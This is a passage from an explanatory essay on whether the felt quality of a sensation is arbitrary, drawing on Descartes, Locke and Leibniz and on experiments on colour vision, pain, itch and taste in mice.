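# Is the felt quality of a sensation arbitrary? Why red looks red and pain hurts

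## What it means to call a sensation arbitrary

Light with a wavelength of about 650 nanometres usually looks red, and a burn usually hurts. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether the same light could have looked green and the same burn could have felt as pleasant as a warm bath, or whether these pairings had to be as they are. Physiologists who study vision and pain have since supplied much of the evidence. One long-standing answer is that sensations are paired with their causes arbitrarily, as names are with things. A common reply is that natural selection favoured the pairings that helped animals survive.

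Philosophers use the word *quale* (plural *qualia*) for the felt quality of an experience, or what the experience is like for the one who has it. The look of a ripe tomato and the sting of a burn are both qualia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* recounts that C. S. Peirce introduced the word into philosophy in 1866 and that later writers narrowed it. For C. I. Lewis in 1929, qualia were properties of "sense-data", inner objects that a person views much as they would view a picture. Many philosophers now use the word for features of experience that represent nothing beyond themselves. Daniel Dennett reserves it for features that are non-physical, impossible to put into words and immune to error, and a philosopher who denies that qualia exist may be denying them only in that narrow sense. The broad sense, what an experience is like, is the right one to start from because it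 leaves open whether qualia are physical.

### Three links

In this report, *assignment* means the pairing of stimuli or brain states with felt qualities. It has three parts. The *stimulus link* runs from an outside cause to a brain state, as when light entering the eye makes cells in the visual cortex fire. The *brain link* runs from that brain state to a felt quality, such as the look of red. The *role link* runs from the felt quality to behaviour, as when someone picks a red tomato over a green one or keeps away from a stove that once burned them.

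People often defend a claim about one link with evidence about another. Suppose a surgeon could cross two nerves so that red light set off the brain activity that green light used to set off. If the patient then reported that tomatoes looked green, the surgeon would have changed only the link between light and brain activity. The activity would still feel the way it did before, so the operation wouldn't show whether it could have felt different. Similarly, animals that avoid damage live longer, which explains why they have some state that makes them avoid it, but explaining why that state feels bad takes a further argument.

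The link between brain activity and felt quality is the hard one to study, because an experimenter can measure light, nerve activity and behaviour, but learns about another person's felt qualities mainly from what that person says and does.

### Four senses of "arbitrary"

The usual model of an arbitrary pairing is the one between a word and its meaning. "Arbitrary" can mean four things there:

- *Without resemblance*: the label is not like the thing it labels.
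- *Contingent*: the pairing holds, but it could have been otherwise.
- *Unexplained*: nothing about the label or the thing accounts for their going together.
- *Interchangeable without practical effect*: if everyone exchanged this label for another, consistently, everything would work as before.

The word "dog" is arbitrary in all four senses. It neither looks nor sounds like a dog. French speakers say *chien*, and Barker and Bozic (2024), in *Forms, Mechanisms, and Roles of Iconicity in Spoken Language*, repeat the old argument that if the nature of a thing fixed its name, there would be only one language. Nothing about the animal or the sound explains the match. *Iconicity in English and Spanish and Its Relation to Lexical Category* quotes the linguists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom, who saw no reason to say "dog" rather than "cat" except that everyone else does. And if all English speakers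 swapped the two words, in speech and in print, the change would make no practical difference.

The four properties are easy to confuse because "dog" has all of them, but some words have only some. Linguists have also defined arbitrariness in different ways. *Is un stylo sharper than une épée?* compares Charles Hockett's definition, the lack of any "physical or geometric resemblance" between form and meaning, with one by Dingemanse and colleagues, in which only social convention connects the two. Some words meet one definition but not the other. English nouns for abstract ideas tend to be longer than nouns for concrete things, so length is a clue to meaning even though a long word does not resemble an abstract idea. A word can also resemble what it means and still be contingent. A rooster's call is *cock-a-doodle-doo* in English, *kikeriki* in German and *cocorico* in French. All three imitate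 the bird, yet any of them could have been different.

A thermometer scale further separates the senses of "arbitrary". The numeral 30 is not warm, so it does not resemble a hot afternoon in quality, although the numbers share an order and spacing with the temperatures. The Celsius scale is contingent, since Fahrenheit's would have worked too, but it has an explanation. Its makers fixed it by the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the interval into a hundred parts. Whether its labels are interchangeable depends on how they are exchanged. Anders Celsius, the Swedish astronomer who devised the scale in 1742, put 0 at boiling and 100 at freezing, and others reversed it within a few years. Either direction works if everyone knows which is in use. Swapping only the numerals 20 and 90, however, would make the reading jump up and then down as a kettle warms.

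Likewise, a sensation that does not resemble its cause need not be arbitrary, because their pairing may still have an explanation, and may even be necessary. The look of red does not seem to resemble an electromagnetic wave, but that alone does not show that red light could just as well have looked green.

### Why no wavelength has a colour of its own

Colour vision in daylight begins with three types of light-sensitive cell in the retina, the long-, middle- and short-wavelength (L, M and S) cones. Stockman and Rider (2023), in *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities*, put the peak absorption of the cones' pigments at about 552, 530 and 417 nanometres. Estimates differ a little, and *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices* gives 560, 530 and 425. Calling the L cone the "red" cone is misleading, because light at its peak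 looks yellowish green. Light at 650 nanometres excites the L cones rather weakly, and the M cones much less.

A single cone cannot register wavelength at all. Its output depends only on how fast it absorbs photons, a rule that physiologists call univariance, so a dim light near its peak and a bright light far from it can have the same effect. Information about wavelength comes from comparing cones of different types. Morimoto (2024), in *Mechanisms of human color constancy underpinning stable visual perception*, gives the calculation for light that reaches the eye from a surface. For the L cones it is

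l = ∫ L(λ) I(λ) R(λ) dλ

Here λ is wavelength, I(λ) is the energy of the illumination at that wavelength, R(λ) is the share that the surface reflects, and L(λ) is the sensitivity of the L cones. Multiplying the three at each wavelength and adding up the results reduces the whole spectrum to one number. The M and S cones each give one more number in the same way.

Very different spectra can therefore produce the same three numbers. Lights that differ physically but look the same are called *metamers*. Stockman and Rider give the example of a yellow light that matches a mixture of red and green lights. Some colours, such as magenta, can be produced only by a mixture of wavelengths. People differ somewhat in their pigments and in how their lenses filter light, so two lights that match for one person may not quite match for another.

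The next stage after the cones is *opponent coding*, in which nerve cells respond to differences between cone signals. One channel compares L with M, and another compares S with L and M together. Writers often equate these channels with the way we experience red as opposed to green and blue as opposed to yellow, but *Pattern forming mechanisms of color vision* warns against this. The wavelengths that isolate each channel only roughly match those at which people see pure red, green, blue or yellow. Researchers also disagree about how and where the brain combines the signals into a hue, so the useful phrase "the brain state for red" refers to something nobody has yet identified.

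The colour we see also depends on a surface's surroundings. *Colour constancy* is the tendency of a surface to keep roughly the same apparent colour when the illumination changes. In Morimoto's worked example, a surface that looks purple in white light produces L, M and S cone responses of 1.00, 0.79 and 0.72 under an orange lamp, and 0.49, 0.48 and 1.00 under a bluish one. A normal observer still sees much the same colour despite this large change in the signals at the eye.

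Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, showed the converse, that the same light can look like different colours. He lit a patchwork of more than a hundred coloured papers with three projectors and adjusted them until one paper sent the eye exactly the light that another had sent before. McCann, Parraman and Rizzi (2014) explain in *Reflectance, illumination, and appearance in color constancy* that a red paper still looked red when it sent the same light as a green one. In *The Constancy of Colored After-Images*, Zeki, Cheadle and colleagues (2017) used a similar patchwork and set the lamps so that a green patch reflected more long-wave than middle-wave light. The patch still looked green, though it would have looked white or light grey with everything around it hidden.

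Colour constancy has limits. McCann and colleagues describe a white raft on a lake at dawn, with one face lit by the sun and the other by the sky. Observers choose white for both faces when asked which paint would match the raft's surface. The question about felt quality is which paints an artist would need to depict the raft, and for that they choose a slightly yellow white for the sunlit face and a slightly blue grey for the other.

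"650 nanometres looks red" is shorthand for what happens when a person with ordinary vision sees that light by itself. Even for one observer, many different lights can produce the same colour, and the colour a light produces can change with its surroundings. Both facts have explanations, so neither makes colour arbitrary in the sense of unexplained. Metamers, which are different lights that look the same, occur because different lights can excite the eye's three cone types equally. Colour constancy, the tendency of a surface to keep its colour as the lighting changes, comes at least in large part from comparisons across a scene. But these explanations concern only the stimulus link, meaning which lights lead to the same brain state. They don't explain why that state looks red.

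### From damage to pain

For a burn, the counterparts of the cones are *nociceptors*, nerve endings that respond to damage or the threat of it. Their two main kinds of fibre are Aδ fibres, which have a thin insulating sheath and carry the quick, sharp "first pain", and C-fibres, which are uninsulated and much slower. According to *Skin innervation and its in vitro modeling*, C-fibres that respond only to heat begin to fire between 41 and 48 °C, and Aδ fibres at about 47 °C. Harmless warmth excites a different set of C-fibres, so the signals from a warm bath and a burn already differ before they reach the brain.

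The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) distinguishes pain from *nociception*, the nervous system's encoding of harmful stimuli. It defines pain as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that is. Each can occur without the other. *Nociception versus Pain*, from the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of a patient under general anaesthesia whose heart rate and blood pressure rise when the surgeon cuts. The patient has nociception but feels no pain. After a stroke, some patients have pain without nociception.

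The spinal cord can jerk a hand away from a flame without help from the brain, so the hand can move whether or not anything hurts. This makes the reflex a poor example of the link between how pain feels and what it does. Nursing the burn, or avoiding the stove the next week, is a better example.

### Could not have been otherwise, in which sense?

The IASP's definition of pain includes the word "unpleasant", so by that definition a pleasant pain is impossible, just as a married bachelor is. This follows from the definition and tells us nothing about nerves. The substantive question is whether the brain state that a burn causes could have felt pleasant, in which case it would not have been pain. "Could" has several meanings here too.

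The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) explains necessity and contingency with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. A statement is necessary if it is true in all of them, and contingent if it is true in some and false in others. A statement is *logically* necessary, in a sense broad enough to include the meanings of words, if denying it is a contradiction, as with "all bachelors are unmarried". *Metaphysical* necessity comes from what things are. Gold has atomic number 79, and a substance with atomic number 78 would not be gold, even if it were yellow and heavy. Chemists had to discover this by experiment, so some necessary truths can't be worked out by reasoning alone. *Nomic* necessity comes from the laws of nature, which rule out travel faster than light. Many philosophers think those laws could have been different, which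 would make the speed limit nomically necessary but metaphysically contingent. Others hold that the laws could not have differed, which would make the limit metaphysically necessary too.

Philosophers disagree about whether the link between brain states and feelings is arbitrary. David Chalmers argued in 1996 that the physical facts do not metaphysically fix the mental ones. Frank Jackson argued in 1998 that they do, and that ideal reasoning could derive the mental facts from the physical. Others take a middle position and compare the case to gold. They hold that the physical facts fix the feeling, but that no reasoning from those facts alone would reveal it. If they are right, being able to imagine a pleasant burn does little to show that the link is arbitrary, since someone ignorant of chemistry can also seem to imagine gold with atomic number 78, which is impossible.

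These positions draw on different theories of what an experience is. *Identity theory* is the view that each kind of experience is a kind of brain state, so the brain link joins a thing to itself and could not have been otherwise. *Functionalism* is the view that typical causes and effects define a mental state, so pain is whatever state usually results from damage and leads to avoidance. *Dualism* is the view that felt qualities exist in addition to anything physical, so the brain link joins two different things, perhaps by a law of nature. *Epiphenomenalism*, usually a form of dualism, is the view that the brain causes felt qualities but that these have no physical effects, so the brain state causes everything that, given the role link, the feeling seems to cause.

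Each theory has a standard difficulty. Functionalists have to respond to the case of two people who behave alike although one sees red where the other sees green. Identity theorists face the explanatory gap, which is that physical facts do not seem to explain why a brain state feels the way it does. Dualists have to explain how something non-physical could move a hand. Epiphenomenalists, who say that nothing non-physical ever has physical effects, have to explain why people talk about their pain.

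## A pinprick, a marigold and a violet: Descartes, Locke and Leibniz

Philosophers argued about why sensations go with their causes long before identity theory and functionalism were named. René Descartes, John Locke and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz all believed that God had paired motions in bodies with sensations in minds. They disagreed about whether God had a reason for each pairing, what kind of reason it was, and whether people could discover it.

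### Pain in the foot

Descartes explains how an injured foot comes to hurt in his Sixth Meditation (1641; in modernised English in Humanities LibreTexts' *Meditations 5 and 6*). He compares the nerves to a cord running from the foot to the brain. An injury pulls the cord at the foot, which moves an inner part of the brain, and this movement gives the mind a sensation of pain as if in the foot. Only the movement in the brain affects the mind directly, so if something tugs the nerve at the calf or the thigh and moves the same part of the brain in the same way, the person feels pain in a healthy foot. Descartes had heard that amputees sometimes feel pain in a limb they no longer have.

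Descartes says that each kind of movement in this part of the brain always produces the same kind of sensation, but he thought this brain link was contingent. God could have made the same movement indicate something else to the mind, such as the movement itself, whether in the brain, in the foot or somewhere between them. Descartes says that no alternative, however, would have done as much to keep the body well. Pain prompts the mind to get rid of whatever is harming the foot. Likewise, a dry throat produces thirst because the most useful thing to know at that moment is that the body needs drink.

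So Descartes held that the pairing could have been different, but that God chose this one because it is useful. Many later writers kept the argument but replaced God with natural selection.

Descartes also considered people with dropsy, a disease in which the body retains too much water. They feel thirsty although drinking makes them worse. He argued that a fixed pairing has to suit the usual case, since it is better for a dry throat to mislead the occasional patient than everyone who is well.

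However, none of the alternatives Descartes lists is a pleasant feeling. He compares pain with a neutral awareness that something is moving. Elsewhere in the Meditation he makes a similar contrast with a sailor, who sees that his ship needs repairs but does not feel the damage. That comparison may show why a feeling that hurts protects the body better than mere information would, but it doesn't show that pain does better than a pleasant feeling that also made people protect the foot.

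Whether a pleasant feeling could have done that depends on the role link, and Descartes himself gives a reason to doubt that link. Reviewing what he once learned from his senses, he asks why a "curious tugging in the stomach" should tell him to eat, and why a sensation of pain should lead to distress. He finds no connection, "or none that I understand", and can say only that nature taught him so. If there is no connection, God could have joined the decision to eat to some other sensation, and the body would have been fed just as well. Usefulness would then explain why hunger and injury produce states that make people act, but not why those states feel as they do.

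The argument explains even less about colour. Descartes says that bodies differ in ways that correspond to the differences among our perceptions of them, though perhaps they don't resemble those perceptions. He doesn't say why one body should look blue and another yellow, rather than the reverse.

### Ideas "annexed" to motions

In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume I* (1689), Locke begins with resemblance. He uses "idea" for whatever the mind immediately perceives, including sensations. Our ideas of a body's *primary qualities*, such as its shape, number and motion, resemble those qualities. A grain of wheat keeps such qualities however finely we divide it. *Secondary qualities*, such as colours, tastes and smells, are only powers to produce ideas in us, and those ideas resemble nothing in the body. Locke says that most ideas of sensation are no more like things outside us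 than names are like the ideas they call up. This is the comparison with words again, but Locke uses it only to make a point about resemblance.

Locke supposes that particles too small to see travel from a violet to the eyes and nose, where their motions cause the ideas of a blue colour and a sweet scent. He argues that it should be no harder to believe that God would "annex" these ideas to motions so unlike them than to believe that steel cutting into flesh causes pain. Everyone accepts that it does, though pain is nothing like the motion of the steel. The comparison answers the objection that an idea is too unlike a motion to be joined to it, but it doesn't show that God could just as well have joined blue to a different motion.

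Locke's explanation of pain itself is much like Descartes's. He says God attached pain to many things to warn us of harm, and he supports this by looking at which stimuli hurt. Heat is pleasant up to a point and a torment slightly beyond it. Very bright light hurts the eyes, but the deepest darkness does not, because it does them no damage. Extreme cold hurts because, like extreme heat, it destroys the moderate warmth the body needs.

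Colours are different. Locke imagines a violet producing in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. The first man would still call violets blue and marigolds yellow. He would tell the flowers apart as reliably as anyone, and he and his neighbours would understand each other. Locke says nobody could ever discover the difference, because one man's mind cannot pass into another man's body. If he is right, the two colours could be swapped without practical effect, though modern work on colour inversion has made it less clear that the swap would go unnoticed.

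Locke was "very apt to think" that an object usually produces much the same idea in everyone, but he declined to give his reasons because he thought the question had little practical use. In his example, the two men would differ because of "the different structure of our organs". The same flower would then set off different motions in their bodies, so the example, like that of the surgeon's crossed nerves, changes the stimulus link and may leave the brain link unchanged.

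### Did Locke think the link was arbitrary?

Locke discusses this most fully in Book IV of the *Essay* (volume 2 of the Project Gutenberg edition), where he argues that, for all anyone knows, God could have given matter the power to think. He writes that, as far as we can conceive, motion can produce only motion. When we allow that it produces pain or the idea of a colour, we can't explain how from our ideas, and can only attribute the effect to "the good pleasure of our Maker".

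Ott (2016), in *Leibniz on Sensation and the Limits of Reason*, stresses the words "as far as we can conceive". On his reading, Locke means that our concepts are too poor for us to construct an explanation, though there may be one. Ott calls this passage the closest Locke comes to saying that the link has no explanation. Yet later in the same chapter, Locke says we can attribute the connection between bodies and sensations only to "the arbitrary determination of that All-wise Agent". He contrasts this connection with the angles of a triangle, which must add up to two right angles. He says we can't conceive of any power that could have made them add up to something else, but we find no such tie between bodies and sensations.

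But Locke makes these remarks while discussing the causes of human ignorance, and he is describing what people can discover. He also ascribes the cohesion of matter and the basic rules by which bodies pass on motion to God's "arbitrary will". On this account, the link between a violet and the look of blue is no more arbitrary than the result of a collision between billiard balls. Elsewhere he says that God's laws for producing sensations are "suitable to his wisdom and goodness, though incomprehensible to us". Locke seems to use "arbitrary" to mean dependent on a will, and a wise God could have reasons for what he wills.

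In *Leibniz's New Essays*, Bennett attributes a stronger view to Locke. According to Bennett, Locke held it to be a "sheerly brute fact" that a certain texture of surface looks blue, and thought that God could just as well have made it look green. Locke does write as though the pairing were contingent. But a brute fact has no explanation, and Locke's remark about laws that suit God's wisdom suggests he thought the pairing had one, even if people cannot grasp it. In the terms set out earlier, Locke held that the sensation of blue does not resemble its cause, that the pairing is probably contingent, and that we cannot explain it, but he did not claim that it has no explanation.

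### Leibniz's reply

Leibniz answered Locke point by point in the *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue in which Philalethes speaks for Locke and Theophilus for Leibniz. Leibniz finished the book at about the time Locke died and never published it. Bennett says this was partly because he had hoped Locke would reply. In the chapter on simple ideas, available in modernised English from Early Modern Texts, Philalethes repeats the comparison with steel and pain. Theophilus objects that ideas of colour and pain are not arbitrary, because God does not act in a "disorderly and unreasoned" way.

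Leibniz based this on the *principle of sufficient reason*. Ott quotes a version of it from the *Monadology*, a late summary of Leibniz's philosophy: every fact has "a sufficient reason why it is thus and not otherwise". Applied to the violet, the argument goes like this:

1. Every fact has a reason why it is so and not otherwise.
2. A violet gives people a sensation of blue and not of yellow.
3. So there is a reason why it gives them blue and not yellow.
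4. God's decision can be that reason only if God had grounds for preferring blue.

Knowing that the violet causes the sensation explains why the sensation occurred when it did, but not why the violet produces blue rather than yellow. The argument doesn't make the pairing necessary, though. Bennett points out that for Leibniz, God could have arranged things differently but had a reason for his choice. Descartes also thought the pairing was contingent, but he explained it by the sensation's usefulness, whereas Leibniz looked for an explanation in the relation between the sensation and its cause.

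He found it in what he called *expression*. One thing expresses another, he wrote in 1678, when it contains relations that correspond to the relations in the other. His example is a circle projected onto a plane as an ellipse. A hoop held in front of a lamp can cast such an ellipse on a tilted board. Every point on the hoop has a matching point on the shadow, and the points keep their order around the curve, although the distances between them change. Anyone who knows where the lamp and the board are can work out the hoop's shape from its shadow. In the same way, Leibniz thought, a sensation can look or feel nothing like its cause and still match it part by part.

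Philalethes objects that pain is not like a pin, and that the same water can feel warm to one hand and cold to the other, which seems odd if warmth has a natural relation to its cause. Theophilus grants that pain is unlike the movement of the pin, but suggests that it resembles the motions the pin causes in the body, so his claim is about the brain link. He answers the second objection by saying that a hand has motions of its own, which combine with those of the water, so hands in different states feel the water differently. This is a good answer, because a regular law gives different results when the starting conditions differ.

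Another difficulty is that blue seems uniform, with no parts to match anything. Leibniz replied that a sensation contains perceptions too small and too numerous to notice one by one. Puryear's *Thought, Color, and Intelligibility in the New Essays* quotes Leibniz's example of a cogwheel spinning so fast that its teeth vanish and a continuous, transparent ring seems to replace them. The ring looks simple, although it consists of teeth and gaps seen in quick succession.

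The cogwheel shows that something can look simpler than it is, but not that blue is such a case. Leibniz argued mainly that we can reasonably expect an effect to correspond to its cause. He added that no one could be sure that blue doesn't correspond to its cause, since no one has distinct knowledge of either the sensation or the motions that produce it. Bennett welcomes the idea that people don't know everything about their own minds, but is "less enthusiastic" about the conjecture that seeing blue involves something that maps onto movements in a blue surface.

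### Seasons and compass points

Ott objects that even if Leibniz was right and sensations do express their causes, this would not explain why a violet looks blue and not yellow. He uses an example he credits to Steinhart, in which someone pairs the four seasons with the four points of the compass and preserves the relation "is the opposite of". Summer and winter are opposites, as are spring and autumn, so each pair must go with opposite points.

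There are 24 ways to pair four seasons with four points, since winter can take any of four, spring any of the remaining three, summer either of the last two, and autumn whatever is left (4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). If the pairing must preserve opposites, winter can still take any of the four points, but summer then has to take the point facing it. Spring can take either of the two that remain, and autumn gets the other. That leaves 4 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 8 pairings:

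| Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Direction of the year around the compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | East | South | West | Clockwise |
| North | West | South | East | Anticlockwise |
| East | South | West | North | Clockwise |
| East | North | West | South | Anticlockwise |
| South | West | North | East | Clockwise |
| South | East | North | West | Anticlockwise |
| West | North | East | South | Clockwise |
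| West | South | East | North | Anticlockwise |

All eight preserve opposites, so that relation gives no reason to choose one over another. Requiring the year to run clockwise leaves four. To choose among these, we need a reason to pair a particular season with a particular point. A person in the northern hemisphere might put winter in the north because both are cold, and the clockwise rule then fixes the other three seasons.

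Leibniz's definition requires corresponding relations, and Ott finds nothing in Leibniz to suggest that every relation must be preserved. But Ott argues that a stricter definition would not help, because if another assignment of sensations, such as a systematic exchange of colours, preserves all the same relations, there is no explanation of why people have the actual one. In 1928 Max Newman proved a related point about structure in general, that any collection with the right number of members can be organised to have a given structure.

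The example of the hoop and its shadow makes expression seem to explain more than it does. A hoop can cast many different ellipses, and the positions of the lamp and the board determine which one appears. Leibniz doesn't identify anything comparable that would make the violet look blue rather than yellow.

Structure can sometimes be enough, as Leibniz's answer to another puzzle shows. William Molyneux had asked Locke whether a man born blind who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch could also do so by sight if he became able to see. Leibniz thought he could, provided someone told him that one of the objects was a cube and the other a sphere. The man could both see and feel that a cube has eight corners and a sphere has none, and only one way of matching sight to touch preserves that difference. Ott likewise notes that philosophers seldom imagine people whose experiences of shape are swapped,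 because someone who saw cubes as spheres would soon find out. So the objection works for colours only if they lack a difference of this kind.

Leibniz's account does rule out a God who assigns sensations to minds at random. Ott thinks Locke could have agreed with that, since he too held that God gave us sensations as marks for telling things apart. Ott sees no real disagreement between the two here, and thinks Leibniz exaggerated both the arbitrariness of Locke's view and the power of his own. Martha Bolton (2011) thinks they did disagree, because Leibniz held that a sensation carries information by sharing a structure with its cause, and Locke denied it. Descartes's followers were also closer to Leibniz than he supposed. Theophilus says they missed the orderly relation between sensations and their causes, but Descartes had written that differences in bodies correspond to differences in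 sensation.

Ott leaves open whether the need to survive might explain some pairings, such as acid and its taste. That would repeat Descartes's argument, and it would explain a pairing only where the choice of sensation affects the body.

### The best possible world

Ott finds a better answer elsewhere in Leibniz's philosophy, though Leibniz never explicitly gave it. Leibniz believed that God created the best of all possible worlds, the one that combines the greatest variety with the simplest means and in which every substance expresses every other. He also believed that each substance has a complete concept, from which everything that will ever be true of it follows, including its sensations. On this view, a person sees blue at a certain moment because God created that person, whose concept includes that sensation, and God did so because the best world includes exactly that person.

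This would satisfy the principle of sufficient reason, but it wouldn't explain what is good about blue in particular. Ott accepts this and compares it with suffering, which a follower of Leibniz believes is for the best but can't say how. He also admits that the answer works only if one world is better than all the others, which may be impossible to prove. He still thinks turning two problems into one is progress.

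But the case of the violet and the marigold makes that assumption hard to defend. If a world were exactly like ours except that everyone's sensations of blue and yellow were exchanged, and the exchange preserved every relation among sensations, the two worlds would seem equal in variety and simplicity. God would then have no reason to create one rather than the other. A defender of Leibniz could say that no such exchange is possible, or that blue suits violets better for some further reason. Either claim would need its own argument, and a good argument for it would explain why violets look blue without appealing to the best possible world.

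### Other readings of Leibniz

*Leibniz's Metaphysics of Color* notes that Leibniz made many remarks on colour but left no systematic theory, and scholars disagree about what he meant. Alison Simmons argued in 2001 that he intended his talk of resemblance as literally as possible. Ott agrees that literal resemblance would solve the problem, because a sensation built from tiny copies of its cause could not have been any different. But he thinks Leibniz's text counts against this reading. Leibniz calls the resemblance imperfect and describes it in terms of an orderly relation, and it is hard to see how even a tiny perception of a sound could resemble a vibrating string. Pauline Phemister (2011) holds that the link is natural and intelligible because the soul's perceptions map onto the body's motions throughout. Ott's objection applies to her reading too if swapping two sensations would leave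 the mapping intact.

Scholars also disagree about whether a sensation of blue is a collection of tiny perceptions or something new that arises from them. Leibniz described it both ways. If the sensation is just the collection, it is a mistake to ask why the collection produces it, much as an identity theorist would say it is a mistake to ask why a brain state produces pain.

Ott adds that Leibniz was asking what colours and sounds are, and why we perceive these qualities and not others, rather than asking about felt quality in the modern sense. Simmons and others think he was discussing what experience is like. The counting argument doesn't depend on who is right, because it applies to any set of items that someone tries to pick out by their relations alone.

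Leibniz admitted that part of the link would stay unexplained. He told Queen Sophie Charlotte of Prussia that even if red were the rotation of small globes, we could not understand why the rotation should produce exactly the perception we have. Puryear argues that this admission conflicts with another part of the *New Essays*. Leibniz maintained there that a thing's qualities, miracles aside, must be explicable from its nature. He concluded that matter does not think, because no one can explain thought by the sizes, shapes and motions of matter. But he also conceded that no one can explain the look of a colour in that way. By the same reasoning, colours would not belong to bodies, though Leibniz firmly believed that they did.

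One possible defence is that the gap for colour is temporary, since Leibniz sometimes hoped science would uncover the inner structure of such qualities. Puryear replies that Leibniz was probably hoping only to learn which motions go with which colours, and that we can learn which brain events go with which thoughts in the same way. He does not call Leibniz's position inconsistent, because he has not considered every possible defence. But he thinks colour should have led Leibniz to doubt his principle, since a quality can belong to a body even if no one can explain how it arises from the body's nature.

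## Mice, monkeys and people given new receptors or altered colours

Descartes thought that a tug anywhere along the nerve from the foot would feel like an injury to the foot. In the 1820s and 1830s, the German physiologist Johannes Müller generalised observations of this kind into the *law of specific nerve energies*, which holds that the kind of sensation a person has depends on which nerve is active, whatever activated it. Pressing on a closed eye makes people see a patch of light. A weak electric current causes a flash in the eye, a noise in the ear and a sour taste on the tongue. Müller's student Emil du Bois-Reymond imagined a surgeon crossing the nerves of the eye and the ear, and concluded that the patient would hear lightning and see thunder.

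Physiologists call a pathway that obeys this law a *labelled line*. Its activity produces the same kind of sensation whatever triggers it, just as a doorbell makes the same sound whether a visitor presses the button or a damp wire closes the circuit. The law concerns the stimulus link, and it implies that connecting a stimulus to a different line will change what that stimulus feels like. Biologists can now do this without crossing any nerves, by moving a receptor, a protein that makes a cell react to a particular stimulus, from one kind of cell to another.

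### A bitter chemical that mice seek out

Mice have separate taste cells for sweet and bitter substances. In 2005, researchers in San Diego and Bethesda gave mice the human receptor for phenyl-β-D-glucopyranoside, a chemical that tastes bitter to people but that ordinary mice ignore. They put the receptor in the bitter cells of some mice and in the sweet cells of others.

Each mouse could then drink from a bottle of plain water or one containing the chemical. Mice with the receptor in their bitter cells avoided the chemical, while mice with the same receptor in their sweet cells strongly preferred it. The researchers tested eight mice of each kind. A drug in the animals' food switched on the receptor in the sweet cells, and without the drug these mice showed no preference.

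Since the chemical and the receptor were the same in both groups, the difference in behaviour must have come from the cells. The team got a matching result with spiradoline, a synthetic opioid that mice normally can't taste. Mice with an engineered spiradoline receptor in their bitter cells avoided the drug, whereas mice with that receptor in their sweet cells had been keen to drink it in an earlier experiment.

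The wiring behind this behaviour doesn't seem to depend on experience. The researchers also bred mice whose bitter cells could not signal until adulthood. Once the cells began to work, the mice avoided bitter substances as normal mice do.

*Sweet Taste Is Complex*, a review of research on sweetness, reports wide agreement that the type of taste cell, not the receptor on it, determines how the animal responds. But biologists have since found taste cells that respond to several tastes, and some of the nerve fibres carrying taste signals to the brain also respond to more than one. The pathways for different tastes are therefore less separate than they looked in 2005.

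### Capsaicin that makes mice scratch

Scientific American's *Scientists Identify Neurons That Register Itch* describes how Liang Han, Xinzhong Dong and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University found nerve cells in mice that carry a receptor called MrgprA3 and respond to chemicals that cause itching. The cells also responded to painful heat, so it was unclear whether their activity caused itch, pain or both. Capsaicin, the hot substance in chilli peppers, normally causes burning pain by acting on a different receptor, TRPV1. Giving it to an ordinary mouse could not settle the question, because it excites many other nerve cells too.

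In 2013 the Johns Hopkins group removed this ambiguity by engineering mice that had TRPV1 only in the itch-linked MrgprA3 cells, so capsaicin could act through TRPV1 on those cells alone. *The functional and anatomical dissection of somatosensory subpopulations using mouse genetics* explains the method: the mice make a gene-editing enzyme only in cells that use the MrgprA3 gene, which lets researchers alter other genes in just those cells.

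To tell itch from pain, researchers often apply a substance to a mouse's cheek. A mouse usually scratches an itchy cheek with a hind paw and wipes a painful one with a forepaw. The engineered mice responded to capsaicin with behaviour typical of itch, not pain. When the group killed the MrgprA3 cells in other mice, those mice scratched much less in response to itchy substances but remained as sensitive to pain as before.

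Later experiments complicated the result. In 2020 Behrang Sharif and colleagues at McGill University stimulated the MrgprA3 cells through the cells' own slow chemical signalling, and the mice scratched. When they instead used light to open fast electrical channels in the same cells, the mice mostly behaved as if in pain. According to IASP, the findings led researchers to revise their theories of how nerves distinguish itch from pain. Yet *Glutamate in primary afferents is required for itch transmission* reports that light made mice scratch, so laboratories have not agreed on the effect of this method. Guo, Jiang and colleagues, in *Pain and itch coding mechanisms of polymodal sensory neurons*, activated a different group of skin nerve cells and saw both itch and pain behaviour, in proportions that depended on the dose.

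It may therefore matter how a nerve cell fires as well as which cell it is. People given itchy substances often report some pricking or burning along with the itch. These findings count against a strict version of Müller's law, in which each nerve pathway produces only one kind of sensation. They don't overturn the 2013 result, in which moving a receptor changed how mice behaved in response to capsaicin.

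### Sweet and bitter without the tongue

Taste signals travel from the tongue through several relays to the insula, a region of the cortex where mice have separate areas for sweet and bitter about two millimetres apart. In *Sweet and bitter taste in the brain of awake behaving animals*, Peng, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2015) used a virus to give nerve cells in these areas a light-sensitive channel, then switched the cells on with a laser.

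In one test, mice could move between two chambers, and the laser came on in only one. Thirteen mice with the channel in the sweet area came to prefer the laser chamber, and fifteen with the channel in the bitter area came to avoid that chamber. In another test, thirsty mice licked water from a spout. Stimulating the bitter area made them stop, and with a strong laser some gagged and tried to clean their mouths, although they had tasted only water. Stimulating the sweet area made mice that were no longer very thirsty lick much more.

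The researchers repeated the licking test on mice that lacked a protein needed for tasting sweet and bitter, and so had never tasted either. They too licked less when the laser stimulated the bitter area and more when it stimulated the sweet one. So in mice, at least part of the link between activity in the taste cortex and drinking or refusing doesn't have to be learned.

None of this evidence distinguishes a sweet taste from a general feeling that something is good. To tell the two apart, Peng and colleagues trained mice to keep licking after a bitter or slightly salty drop and to stop after a sweet one. Mice like weak salt as well as sugar, so they could not solve the task by *valence*, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. Once the mice were right at least 80% of the time, the researchers gave them salty drops while stimulating the sweet area. The mice stopped licking,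 as they had learned to do for sugar.

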